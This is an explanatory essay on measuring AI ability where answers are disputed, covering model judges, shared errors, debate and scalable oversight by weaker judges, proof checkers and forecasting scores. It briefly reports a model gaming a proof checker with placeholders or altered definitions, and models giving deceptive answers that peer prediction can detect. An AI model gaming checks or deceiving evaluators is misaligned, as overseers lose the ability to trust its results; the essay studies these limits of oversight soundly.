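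The model rankings measure agreement with one person, Emery Cooper, who rated nearly all of the critiques. Cooper also rechecked her largest disagreements with the strongest models, which may have moved her ratings towards theirs. But the team deliberately added critiques on which the best models disagreed, which made the test harder for those models. Recognising style may also explain part of the models' scores, since the researchers' own long critiques were almost always strong and the model-written ones tended to be weak.

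This method rewards a model for spotting bad arguments, whereas scoring it on agreement with experts does not. A model could score well even while defending an unpopular conclusion. But a model that correctly grades every objection to consequentialism and deontology may still be unable to determine which theory is right.

Researchers can also test consistency without knowing the right answer. If a model answers yes both when asked whether to report a colleague and when asked whether to keep quiet about the same colleague, at least one answer is wrong. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments by Maximilian Maier and colleagues that tested whether such rewording changed moral answers. The first compared four models with 285 people. But consistency alone is a low standard, because a model that applied one crude rule to every dilemma would meet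 it. Snoswell and colleagues would also require that verdicts fall within a reasonable range and have adequate reasons behind them. None of the 69 studies they surveyed checked whether the reasons a model gave were what produced its verdict.

### Even-handedness as a trained policy

A model can also describe each side's view for supporters of that view to judge, as in the Ideological Turing Test. For example, deontologists would read several defences of deontology, some by deontologists and some by a model, and try to pick out the model's. The test measures whether a model understands a position well enough to state it as its supporters would, not whether it knows which position is better. It also has a low ceiling, because two models tie once readers can only guess and judge each model's text to be genuine half the time.

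Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists passing this test among the aims for its models. The company also trains Claude to avoid strong partisan stances on complex issues and to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. This training makes it harder to compare models on disputed political questions, because a balanced summary may come from a model that has no good answer or from one that has a good answer but was trained to withhold it.

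OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested models on about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles each. GPT-5 graded the responses for five kinds of bias, including presenting a political opinion as the model's own. A model that gave the correct answer to a disputed policy question as its own opinion would therefore be rated more biased than one that gave no answer. OpenAI found about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors. That may be an improvement for users, but it does not show that GPT-5 reasons better about politics.

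Anthropic tested models on 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, such as requests for essays for and against a policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Writing a strong case for both sides takes ability, so the test measures ability as well as a model's policy on political requests. But two equally mediocre essays could score the same as two equally brilliant ones.

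The grading also depended on what counts as even-handed. When GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the same responses, they agreed in 92% of cases, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. The models' higher agreement may reflect similar training more than accuracy. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The two graders' results differed most for Llama 4.

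Instructions can change a model's political answers without changing its abilities. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which users perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral. Anthropic also found that system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, can appreciably affect even-handedness. It tested Claude, Grok 4 and Llama 4 with system prompts and GPT-5 and Gemini without them, so some of the difference in their scores may come from the instructions.

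Researchers can reduce this problem by asking models to grade arguments instead of giving opinions, or by using questions with little political content, such as Newcomb's problem. They can also test the same model before and after the training that shapes its manner. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* does this with Llama 3.1 70B for general beliefs about the world. The comparison is difficult because a model without this training mostly continues text and may not try to answer the question.

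### Whether "more intelligent" has a meaning here

One position is that better reasoning should show even when experts disagree about the final answer. A more intelligent model would notice more hidden assumptions, contradict itself less often, and do better on the parts of a question that can be checked, such as how many jobs a higher minimum wage eliminated in a particular city. The results on rated critiques give this view some support, since newer models usually did better than older ones from the same company. The results for thinking modes count against a strong version of it. If training on mathematics does little to improve a model's judgements of philosophical arguments, performance on questions with known answers is only a rough guide to ability on questions without them.

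The opposing position is that these questions have no neutral standard for good reasoning, because experts disagree about methods as well as conclusions. In the survey by Bourget and Chalmers, 50% of philosophers counted intuition-based philosophy among the most useful or important methods, and 29% rejected it. A philosopher who rejects it will probably give a low grade to an objection that relies on a moral intuition, while a colleague who accepts it may find the same objection decisive. Snoswell and colleagues likewise hold that there are many good theories of moral reasoning and no definitive way to choose among them.

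Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, also argues that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts. He compares intelligence scores to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by their ability to scratch one another. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard as topaz, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard as corundum. The objection is serious for claims about the rate of improvement, which need equal steps, but weaker for ranking models, since the Mohs scale can rank minerals without equal steps.

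The disagreement about methods affects that ordering only when models have different strengths. If one model catches every bad argument that another catches and several more, it is the better judge of arguments on any reasonable weighting. If one model is better at logic and the other notices more of what matters morally in a situation, their order depends on how much weight each ability gets. The first case is more likely when models are several generations apart. GPT-5's loss on the rated critiques was about half that of GPT-3.5, whereas o3-pro and Claude Opus 4.1, released within months of each other, swapped ranks when the researchers changed the measure.

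## Evidence from models that judge and criticise each other

Expert judges are slow and expensive, and they don't stay available. In *EuroExec* (2026), experts graded how well models handled the decisions of European executives. The researchers warn that another group of experts would give different scores, and that once the original group has dispersed, nobody can add a newer model to the comparison without repeating the study. An AI model that grades other models' answers, called a model judge, costs little and can grade each new release as it appears. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), evaluators adopted model judges once the judges' verdicts matched people's well enough on many open-ended tasks, and developers now also use them in training.

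Model judges are known to be sensitive to the wording of the prompt and the order of the answers, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), which notes that most evaluators still take the verdicts as true or apply only rough corrections. The evidence for a judge's reliability can also be circular. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), people had scored 15 of the 54 reference cases, and a model calibrated against those people had labelled the other 39, so most of the judge's measured agreement was with another model.

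The length corrections used for public votes can also go too far with model judges. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for a judge's preference for long answers on Nectar, a dataset with seven answers to each prompt. The correction reduced the share of the best two answers that the judge found from 58% to 52%, because longer answers did rank higher in the reference ranking. However, that ranking came from GPT-4, which itself rewards detail. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) warns that a correction may also hide real improvement by turning moderate differences in quality into ties.

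### How much work a model judge can save

Evaluators can measure a judge's overall error on a small sample and subtract it, instead of listing the judge's faults one by one. Suppose a judge accepts 85% of a model's 10,000 answers. Specialists grade a random 200 of them and accept 90%, while the judge accepts only 84% of the same 200. The judge is about 6 points too strict, so the corrected estimate is 91%. This method is right on average, but the correction is estimated from only 200 answers, and extra verdicts from the judge don't make it more precise.

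Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much the judge can help. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. With unlimited free verdicts, the best possible correction is worth the same as multiplying the number of true labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²).

Their main theorem covers a judge that is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model it grades. In that case ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can reduce the number of true labels needed by a factor of at most 2. An evaluator who would have needed 1,000 true labels without the judge still needs at least 500.

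The proof rests on how little there is to predict. If the model answers a share b of the questions correctly, its true score has a variance of b(1 − b), which is small when b is close to 1. Replace each of the judge's verdicts with the probability that the answer is correct, given that verdict. When this probability is p, the average squared error is p(1 − p), and somebody who guessed at random with those odds would be wrong 2p(1 − p) of the time. The squared error is therefore half the guesser's error rate. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge is no more accurate than the model, the guesser errs at least as often as the model does, which is 1 − b of the time. The judge then leaves unexplained at least

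[(1 − b)/2] / [b(1 − b)] = 1/(2b)

of the variance. So ρ² is at most 1 − 1/(2b), and the saving is at most a factor of 2b.

The actual saving depends on which mistakes the judge makes. In the table, a model is right on 900 of every 1,000 questions and the judge gives 100 wrong verdicts.

| The judge's 100 wrong verdicts | ρ² | Gain factor | True labels needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 100 correct answers, catches every error | 0.44 | 1.8 | about 560 |
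| Rejects 50 correct answers, misses 50 errors | 0.20 | 1.25 | about 800 |
| Accepts everything, misses 100 errors | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |

All three judges are right 90% of the time, so a high agreement rate does not guarantee any saving. It does not guarantee a correct ranking either. Without a correction, a judge with an agreement rate of r can overrate one model by 1 − r and underrate another by the same amount, so at 95% agreement the ranking of two models is guaranteed to be correct only if their scores differ by more than 10 points.

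In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found gains below a factor of two, and often well below, except when the best models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. *The RAT* (2026) reports a similarly disappointing result in practice from adding GPT-4o-mini's verdicts to 200 human-labelled examples. It concludes that large numbers of these verdicts could not replace even a modest amount of human labelling, because the judge accepted too many wrong answers.

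The theorem assumes that specialists label a random sample and that the estimate must be right on average. More importantly, its limit of 2 applies to tasks where judging is about as hard as answering. The limit rises to 4 if the judge makes half as many errors as the model, and to 20 if it makes a tenth as many. The theorem also assumes that somebody can supply true labels. On a contested question, specialists can supply only their own opinions, and correcting a judge against those makes it better at predicting what the specialists think.

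### Different models make the same mistakes

Some evaluators use a panel of judges from different companies, hoping that their mistakes will cancel out. This works only if the mistakes differ. Chance inflates raw agreement here too, since two models that are each right on 90% of questions would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them with independent errors. A better measure is the excess agreement as a share of the largest possible excess,

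k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the two models are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, k is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their version counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same, and it takes account of each model's confidence.

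They applied it to 130 models from a public leaderboard, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Harder questions explained little of this trend, but errors in the answer key could explain some of it. As models improve, miskeyed questions make up a larger share of their apparent mistakes, and on those questions good models will tend to give the same correct answer.

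Similarity also affected the models' verdicts. Nine models judged the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41%. Every judge favoured models that resembled it, including models from other families. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, similarity still correlated with the judge's score, at between 0.35 and 0.65. Barring a judge from grading its own developer's models is therefore not enough to make a comparison fair.

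When errors have an average correlation of r, the errors of N judges average out only as well as those of

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models that estimated unfamiliar quantities. By this formula, 30 answers are worth about 1.65 independent ones. The researchers checked the answer key as well. They flagged 5.5% of the items as possible errors, and removing them made little difference.

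In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people and concludes that asking all three models is only slightly more informative than asking one. This conclusion overstates how much of the correlation comes from shared mistakes, because the errors of two perfect forecasters would also correlate perfectly. If an event has a 30% chance of happening, both will say 30% and be off by the same amount whatever happens.

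Answers to legal questions are fixed in advance, so chance events can't explain why models get the same ones wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but nobody could have identified which one without already knowing the answer.

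Some pairs of models are less alike. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude and Gemini had the lowest error scores over 62 tasks, and their scores correlated at only 0.12. The weaker models' scores correlated at 0.90 on average. Goel and colleagues found the opposite trend, using different tasks and far more models. An evaluator who wants an independent panel should therefore measure how much the judges' errors overlap on the task in question.

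### Judging one error at a time

Dorner and colleagues' limit is loosest when judging is much easier than answering. The proposal by Marro and colleagues that people rule only on narrow claims of error relies on this, because checking whether one counterexample refutes one step is far easier than certifying a whole proof. Their method, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, has six steps:

1. A model, the author, writes a question on a set topic and answers it.
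2. Every other model may object that the question is ill-posed or that the author's answer is wrong. A single successful objection removes the question.
3. A rival model answers the surviving question. If it fails to produce an answer, the author wins.
4. The author either accepts the rival's answer, in which case the rival wins, or points to a specific error or gap.
5. The two models may debate the objection for up to five turns each. The models not involved then vote on that objection alone. A unanimous verdict stands, and otherwise a person decides.
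6. The author wins if the objection succeeds, and the rival wins if it fails.

One dispute concerned a question about operators, a kind of mathematical transformation. The answer gave a correct formula for one measure of an operator's size but called it the "trace norm", which is a different measure. For an operator with eigenvalues 3 and 4, the formula gives 5 and the trace norm is 7. The rival conceded the mistake, and five of the six model judges upheld the objection. The sixth, GPT-3.5, voted for the rival even though it explained that the rival's concession showed the objection was valid. A person could settle the dispute by looking up the definition of the trace norm, without checking the rest of the answer.

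The results go into a Bradley-Terry model, which has the same form as the Elo formula but puts a question in place of the opposing player. The probability that an answer survives is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β − α − δ))),

where β is the strength of the model that answers, α is the usual difficulty of the author's questions, and δ is how much harder this question is than the author's others. If β is 3, α is 1 and δ is 0, the answer has an 88% chance of surviving. If δ is 2, the chance is 50%. The researchers find the values that best fit all the results at once, with a penalty on extreme values, so nobody has to decide beforehand how hard a question is. An answer may survive because the question was easy or because the author missed an error, and the results can't separate these explanations. For this reason α combines skill at writing questions with skill at finding mistakes.

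Marro and colleagues tested eight models in 44 fields of mathematics. Each model wrote one question per field, 352 in total. Even with five attempts per field, GPT-3.5 produced a valid question in only 8 fields, while the four strongest models produced one in all 44. Removing the invalid questions left 1,897 results. The human adjudicators had master's degrees or PhDs in mathematics or computer science and worked for about 90 hours.

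The models' strengths as answerers correlated with their scores on three existing mathematics tests, with rank correlations of 0.85, 0.83 and 0.82. Strengths estimated from some of the questions predicted the results on the rest with 92% accuracy, compared with 65% for always predicting the more common outcome.

### What the correlations show about the best models

The eight models were very unequal in ability, so correlations above 0.8 are less impressive than they sound. The table shows each model's score on AIME 2025, one of the three tests, and the share of its answers in the experiment that GPT-5.4, a stronger model, later judged correct.

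| Model | AIME 2025 | Answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale | 95.8% | 98.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.2% | 96.7% |
| Phi-4 | 20.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.7% | 44.5% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 39.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.8% | 15.7% |

Suppose a method ranked the first four models above the next three and put GPT-3.5 last, but ordered the models within each group at random. Its rank correlation with the AIME scores would average 0.83. The published correlations come from resampled data, which adds noise and tends to lower them, so the real method may do better than this hypothetical one. But they are not evidence that it can rank the top four correctly. Those four were also close to the ceiling, since GPT-5.4 accepted at least 96.7% of the answers from each.

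Newer models could help by writing harder questions, but each question's author must be able to answer it, so the best answerer in the pool faces only questions that a rival has already solved. If all its answers withstand criticism, the data give only a lower bound on its strength, and the penalty on extreme values determines how far above that bound the fit places it. The method could then identify a new leader without measuring its lead, which makes it a poor guide to the rate of progress.

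Marro and colleagues also replaced the human adjudicators with each of the eight models in turn. The ranking of answerers barely changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.98 even when GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o adjudicated. They take this as a sign that people could adjudicate between models more capable than themselves. However, even a poor adjudicator would have had few chances to change the ranking. The human adjudicators had directly decided only 44 of the 1,897 results, and another 17 of their rulings concerned whether a question or its author's own answer was sound. Unanimous panels of models had settled most of the other disputes.

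An answer that survives criticism may still be wrong. To estimate how often, the researchers had GPT-5.4 look for pairs of surviving answers to the same question that contradicted each other. It found 160 among 3,779 pairs, or 4.2%. Among pairs from the four strongest models, the rate was at most 0.4%. This check misses mistakes that two models share, because their answers don't contradict each other. If the author and the panel also share the mistake, the wrong answer draws no objection and counts as a win.

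Marro and colleagues leave open the question of ethics and policy, where a critic often has no definite error to point to. The Aunt Dahlia example from Cooper and colleagues suggests that the method could still work for some questions in these fields, since all three raters distinguished the sound objection from the mistaken one. However, two opposed arguments could both withstand such criticism, and the method would then rate them equally.

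### Checks that need no answer key

The consistency tests that researchers have tried on moral advice also work on forecasts. If a model gives a 70% chance that a law will pass and, asked separately, a 50% chance that it will not, the two figures add up to 120%, so at least one is off by 10 points or more, whatever the true probability is. Goel and colleagues recommend such checks for model judges. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed them in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2024) for models that people can no longer grade directly. They found that a chess engine far stronger than any person sometimes gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions.

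However, a model that gives the law a 10% chance of passing and a 90% chance of failing is consistent, even if the law is almost certain to pass. Developers could also train a model to keep its answers consistent without making them more accurate.

Peer prediction scores an answer by how much it helps to predict another model's answer. A third model estimates the probability of the second model's answer before and after reading the first model's, and the score is

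log₂(probability after / probability before).

If the first answer raises the probability of the second from 50% to 80%, it scores 0.68. If it lowers the probability to 20%, it scores −1.32. An evasive answer leaves the probability unchanged and scores zero. The idea is that models with some knowledge of the same facts can predict one another's answers, while an invented answer helps little with that prediction. Qiu and colleagues (2026) applied this scoring to language models and found that small models could use it to detect deceptive answers from much larger ones, where ordinary model judges failed.

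Peer prediction also fails when models share a misconception. If most models believe the same falsehood, repeating it predicts their answers well and earns a high score. The only model that knows the truth would earn a low score, unless the model making the predictions could infer the others' answers from the correct one. Peer prediction is therefore less reliable on contested questions where one model is ahead of the rest.

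### Settling disagreements before a weaker judge

When two models disagree, an evaluator can have them debate in front of a judge, with each model defending a fixed answer. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a cooperative procedure in which two expert models look for the specific point on which they disagree and may change their minds. A much weaker model, GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, then gave the final answer.

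The test used 620 hard multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two experts was initially right. For the experts, the researchers paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking.

| Procedure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after reading two independent arguments | 57.0% |
| Judge after the experts try to settle their disagreement | 62.1% |
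| Stronger expert alone | 64.6% |

One of the two experts was always right, so choosing between them at random would have scored 50%. Debate did no better than that, and did worse than showing the judge two separate arguments. The cooperative procedure beat debate by about 13 points but still scored lower than always trusting the stronger expert. An evaluator can only do that if they already know which expert is stronger, and then much of the exercise would be unnecessary. The cooperative procedure's advantage disappeared with GPT-4, a stronger model, as the judge.

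The weak judges contributed very little to these results. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Most of the procedure's errors must therefore have occurred when the expert with the right answer gave it up, which Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps. A judge that accepts whatever the experts agree on can't catch these errors.

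How the experts changed their answers explains much of the difference between the two pairs. By the paper's counts, GPT-4o switched away from right answers about as often as from wrong ones (86% and 87% of the time), so its switches gave almost no indication of which answers were right. Kimi K2 abandoned 27% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. The pair with Kimi averaged 67.6%, slightly above Kimi's own 64.9%, while the pair with GPT-4o averaged 56.5%, well below Claude's 64.4%. Comparing models on their ability to recognise a better argument is promising, but telling good switches from bad ones still required an answer key.

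## Evidence from proofs, working solutions and events

A correct proof settles a disagreement about a conjecture, whoever found it. Timing two programs can show which is faster, and counting votes can show who won an election. A model can therefore provide evidence of its ability by proving a theorem, writing a faster program or forecasting an election result, without first persuading an expert. Evaluators can use this evidence even when the model knows more than the people who would otherwise judge it.

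### How a proof checker works

Models must answer FrontierMath Erdős in Lean, a language in which a proof is a chain of small steps. Each step must follow by a fixed rule from a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem. For example, Lean defines addition by two rules: a + 0 is a, and a plus the number after b is the number after a + b. These rules turn 2 + 2 into the number after the number after 2, which is 4. A research proof needs far more steps, and a small program called the kernel checks them all. Anyone who trusts the kernel can accept the proof without trusting the model that wrote it or following the argument.

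A model may still cheat, for example by leaving a placeholder where a step should be or changing a definition so that the conjecture becomes trivially true. Adamczewski and Bloom guard against this with Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the same statement as a trusted copy, uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three, and passes the kernel's check again from the beginning. A false proof could then get through only because of a bug in the kernel, in Comparator or in the sandbox that isolates the submission.

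No program can check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. One of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős holds that for every whole number n above 2, the fraction 4/n is the sum of three different fractions 1/x, 1/y and 1/z. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. But when Lean divides one natural number by another, it rounds down, so 4/5 and 1/2 both become 0. If the formal statement used this division by mistake, x = 2, y = 3 and z = 4 would satisfy it for every n above 4, because 0 = 0 + 0 + 0. The kernel would correctly accept this proof, but it would prove nothing about the real conjecture.

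Sometimes the original question is unclear too. Erdős problem 741 uses the term "density", which mathematicians define in several ways. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an earlier AI system disproved part of the problem under one definition and proved it under another, while a third version remains open. Experts can therefore disagree about the statement, but they can settle its wording before any model attempts a proof. A statement is also usually much shorter than its proof. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom reviewed every statement that the researchers had translated into Lean automatically.

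### Two results from late 2026

Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers in the obvious way takes about n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen found a method in 1969 that needs only about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 others had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and on 24 November it released an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower exponent.

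Maier (2026) points out in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the Lean theorem covers slightly less than the accompanying paper. The theorem applies to programs that add, subtract and multiply. The paper also allows division, and it gives a minimum number of multiplications or divisions for every size of grid. For two grids with n rows, the minimum is n^(9/4)/2, or 131,072 when n is 256. The Lean proof establishes the exponent but not this count. Allowing division makes little difference to the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that division cannot lower it over infinite number systems.

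People have also checked the result in other ways. Rafael Pass and others independently re-proved the October method, and Shpilka wrote it out for other researchers in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026). A small independent site rebuilt the November proof and ran it through two separately written checkers (Go Check Yourself, *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026).

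The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture states that if a reversible map without breaks connects a space to the four-dimensional sphere, then a smooth map also connects them, with no sharp corners in the map or its inverse. An internal OpenAI model disproved it in papers dated 4 December 2026. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean proof concerns a single counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The Lean proof does not cover the papers' further claim that infinitely many such spaces exist.

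The lead paper also gives a second argument for its conclusion, which differs from the Lean proof and builds on mathematics that Kim Morrison helped to develop. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted, but joked that without a Lean proof of this argument "maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison then started a public project to write one and invited readers to have their AIs work on it.

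Such a check would be useful. In October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in algebraic geometry because of a sign error, and none of them had a Lean proof. The manuscripts belonged to a collection of 372 results, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined in *On mass-produced math* a few days after OpenAI released it. They found that 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs and that 14 results had needed repairs, which they call normal for new mathematics. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

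### Open problems as a benchmark

The solution to some open problems is an object that an ordinary program can test, so they do not need a proof checker. A Hadamard matrix, for example, is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. To check one with 668 rows, a program compares 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes a moment. Mathematicians had failed for decades to find one of that size. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the page for a set of open problems with checkable solutions called FrontierMath: Open Problems, records that three people and Claude found one in August 2026.

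Working mathematicians proposed the problems, and each comes with its own checking program, or verifier. In July 2026, Epoch AI expanded the set to 50 and removed two problems whose verifiers might reject a correct solution. Verifiers can also accept answers that don't solve the problem. Adamczewski and Bloom describe another benchmark, HorizonMath, that accepts a formula if its value matches a number known to many digits. A model could just type in the digits, so HorizonMath uses a model judge to reject such answers.

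A verifier can confirm that a proposed object works, but not that no such object exists. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept. If 15 of 50 are impossible, a perfect model would solve 35, and nobody would know that 35 was the maximum. One problem amounts to disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and nobody knew whether that was possible when Epoch AI launched the full set in July. FrontierMath Erdős mostly avoids this difficulty by accepting either a proof or a disproof.

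Epoch AI retires a problem once somebody has solved it, and it does not publish percentage scores. The problem set is therefore more useful for recording what AI has achieved than for comparing models. Deciding how to credit a solution also involves judgement. Mathematicians working with AI solved a problem about an algebraic object called M23, and one of them said it would probably be impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. Epoch AI credited the solution to humans in August. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label and applied it to several problems.

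Judgments of a problem's importance can also change after it is solved. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve a problem in the set, one about hypergraphs. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other model configurations could then solve it at least some of the time. Epoch AI later decided that the problem was not notable enough and removed it.

### Solved problems and the rate of progress

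A single hard proof is strong evidence of ability, because nobody can guess a long proof. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts dozens of open problems that AI, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved within a few months. They include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on 20 November with internal Claude models. Those systems can contribute to mathematics that nobody had solved before, however many of the attempts failed.

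A list of such successes is much weaker evidence about how fast models are improving. Adamczewski and Bloom build on a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who observed that companies announce successes and not failures. Companies also usually leave out the cost and the amount of human help. Even a published success rate depends on the choice of problems. OpenAI's 372 results in October came from about 4,000 problems, a rate of 9%, whereas Leech and colleagues give 45% for an earlier announcement. The fall does not mean that OpenAI's models had become worse at mathematics.

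Leaving out failures also understates the cost of a solution. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures under the rules of FrontierMath Erdős, in attempts that cost $218 and $247. Attempting all 68 conjectures cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the tokens needed to find ten solutions at roughly $2,000, but that figure doesn't show what it would cost to attempt ten problems of unknown difficulty.

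More spending can lengthen the list of solved problems without any improvement in the model. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures, at a total cost of over $220,000. For two of the five, only one of three attempts succeeded. A model with a one in three chance of solving a problem has a 70% chance of at least one success in three independent attempts, and a 98% chance in ten.

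The difficulty of the problems also matters, and nobody knows it beforehand. Suppose difficulty follows a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and a model solves every problem whose difficulty is below its ability.

| Model's ability | Problems solved | Gain since the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | |
| 4 | 16% | 14 points |
| 5 | 50% | 34 points |
| 6 | 84% | 34 points |
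| 7 | 98% | 14 points |

Ability rises by the same amount each time, but the number of solutions seems to accelerate and then slow down. The many solutions of late 2026 could therefore reflect either a sudden jump in ability or steady progress through a range of difficulty that contains many open problems.

FrontierMath Erdős removes several of these uncertainties. Every model attempts the same problems, with no human help and a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved two, while two earlier OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) solved none. A score of 2 to 0 is weak evidence by itself. If GPT-6 Astra and another model were equally good and the two successes fell at random among their 136 attempts, GPT-6 Astra would get both about a quarter of the time. But it also solved the first problem in all five further attempts and the second in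 all three, so its successes were not luck, and an equally able model would very probably have solved at least one of the two problems.

These scores still can't show how much better GPT-6 Astra is, because they also depend on the budget and on formalisation. The model also disproved a conjecture that Erdős first posed in 1931, but it earned no point because the disproof cost $405, which was over the budget. A model may also find a correct argument but run out of money while rebuilding the standard results it relies on in Lean.

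### Ranking above human level

Epoch AI gives three examples of optimisation tasks, in which no answer key caps the score. AlgoTune measures how much models can speed up numerical programs. ALE-bench measures how well they write programs that solve problems under constraints, and PostTrainBench measures how well they carry out the training that other AI models receive after pretraining.

These tasks can rank models far above human level, but equal improvements may not be equally difficult. Cutting a program's running time from 10 seconds to 5 might take one obvious change, while cutting it from 5 to 2.5 might take a new idea. There may also be a limit that nobody knows about. The exponent for matrix multiplication, for example, fell by 0.44 between 1969 and 2024, then by another 0.12 in 2026. It can't fall any further, so a benchmark that used it couldn't show whether the next model was more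 capable.

Direct competition can also rank systems that no human could beat, such as chess engines. The strongest engines make so few mistakes that most of their games from the normal starting position end in draws. Tournament organisers therefore start many games from positions that favour one side, and each pair of engines plays the same position twice, once from each side.

Suppose engine A wins 1.5% of its games against engine B from the normal position, loses 0.5% and draws the rest. It scores 50.5%, and its lead reaches two standard errors after about 800 games. Now suppose that, from the unbalanced positions, A wins 60% of the games in which it has the advantage, B wins 50% of the games in which it does, and the rest are draws. A scores 52.5%, and its lead reaches two standard errors after about 390 games.

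The choice of positions also changes the apparent size of A's lead. Under the Elo formula, a score of 50.5% is a lead of about 3 points and 52.5% is a lead of about 17, even though the engines are the same. The same could happen with AI models if evaluators replaced tasks on which the models usually tie with tasks that separate them more clearly. The ranking would become more certain, but the larger gap would not mean that the leader had improved.

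### Forecasts

Experts often disagree about what will happen, and in time events show who was closer. The most common way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score,

(forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

Suppose that the true chance is 0.7. A forecast of 0.7 then has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and a forecast of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.22. In general, if the true chance is t and the forecast is p, the expected score is

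t(1 − t) + (p − t)².

Honest forecasts earn the best expected score, because the second term is zero only when p equals t. The first term is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove.

A difference of 0.01 is hard to detect because luck has a much larger effect. When the event happens, the forecast of 0.7 beats the forecast of 0.6 by 0.07, and when it does not, it loses by 0.13. The standard deviation of the difference is about 0.092, so the number of independent questions needed for the gap to reach two standard errors is

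(2 × 0.092 / 0.01)²,

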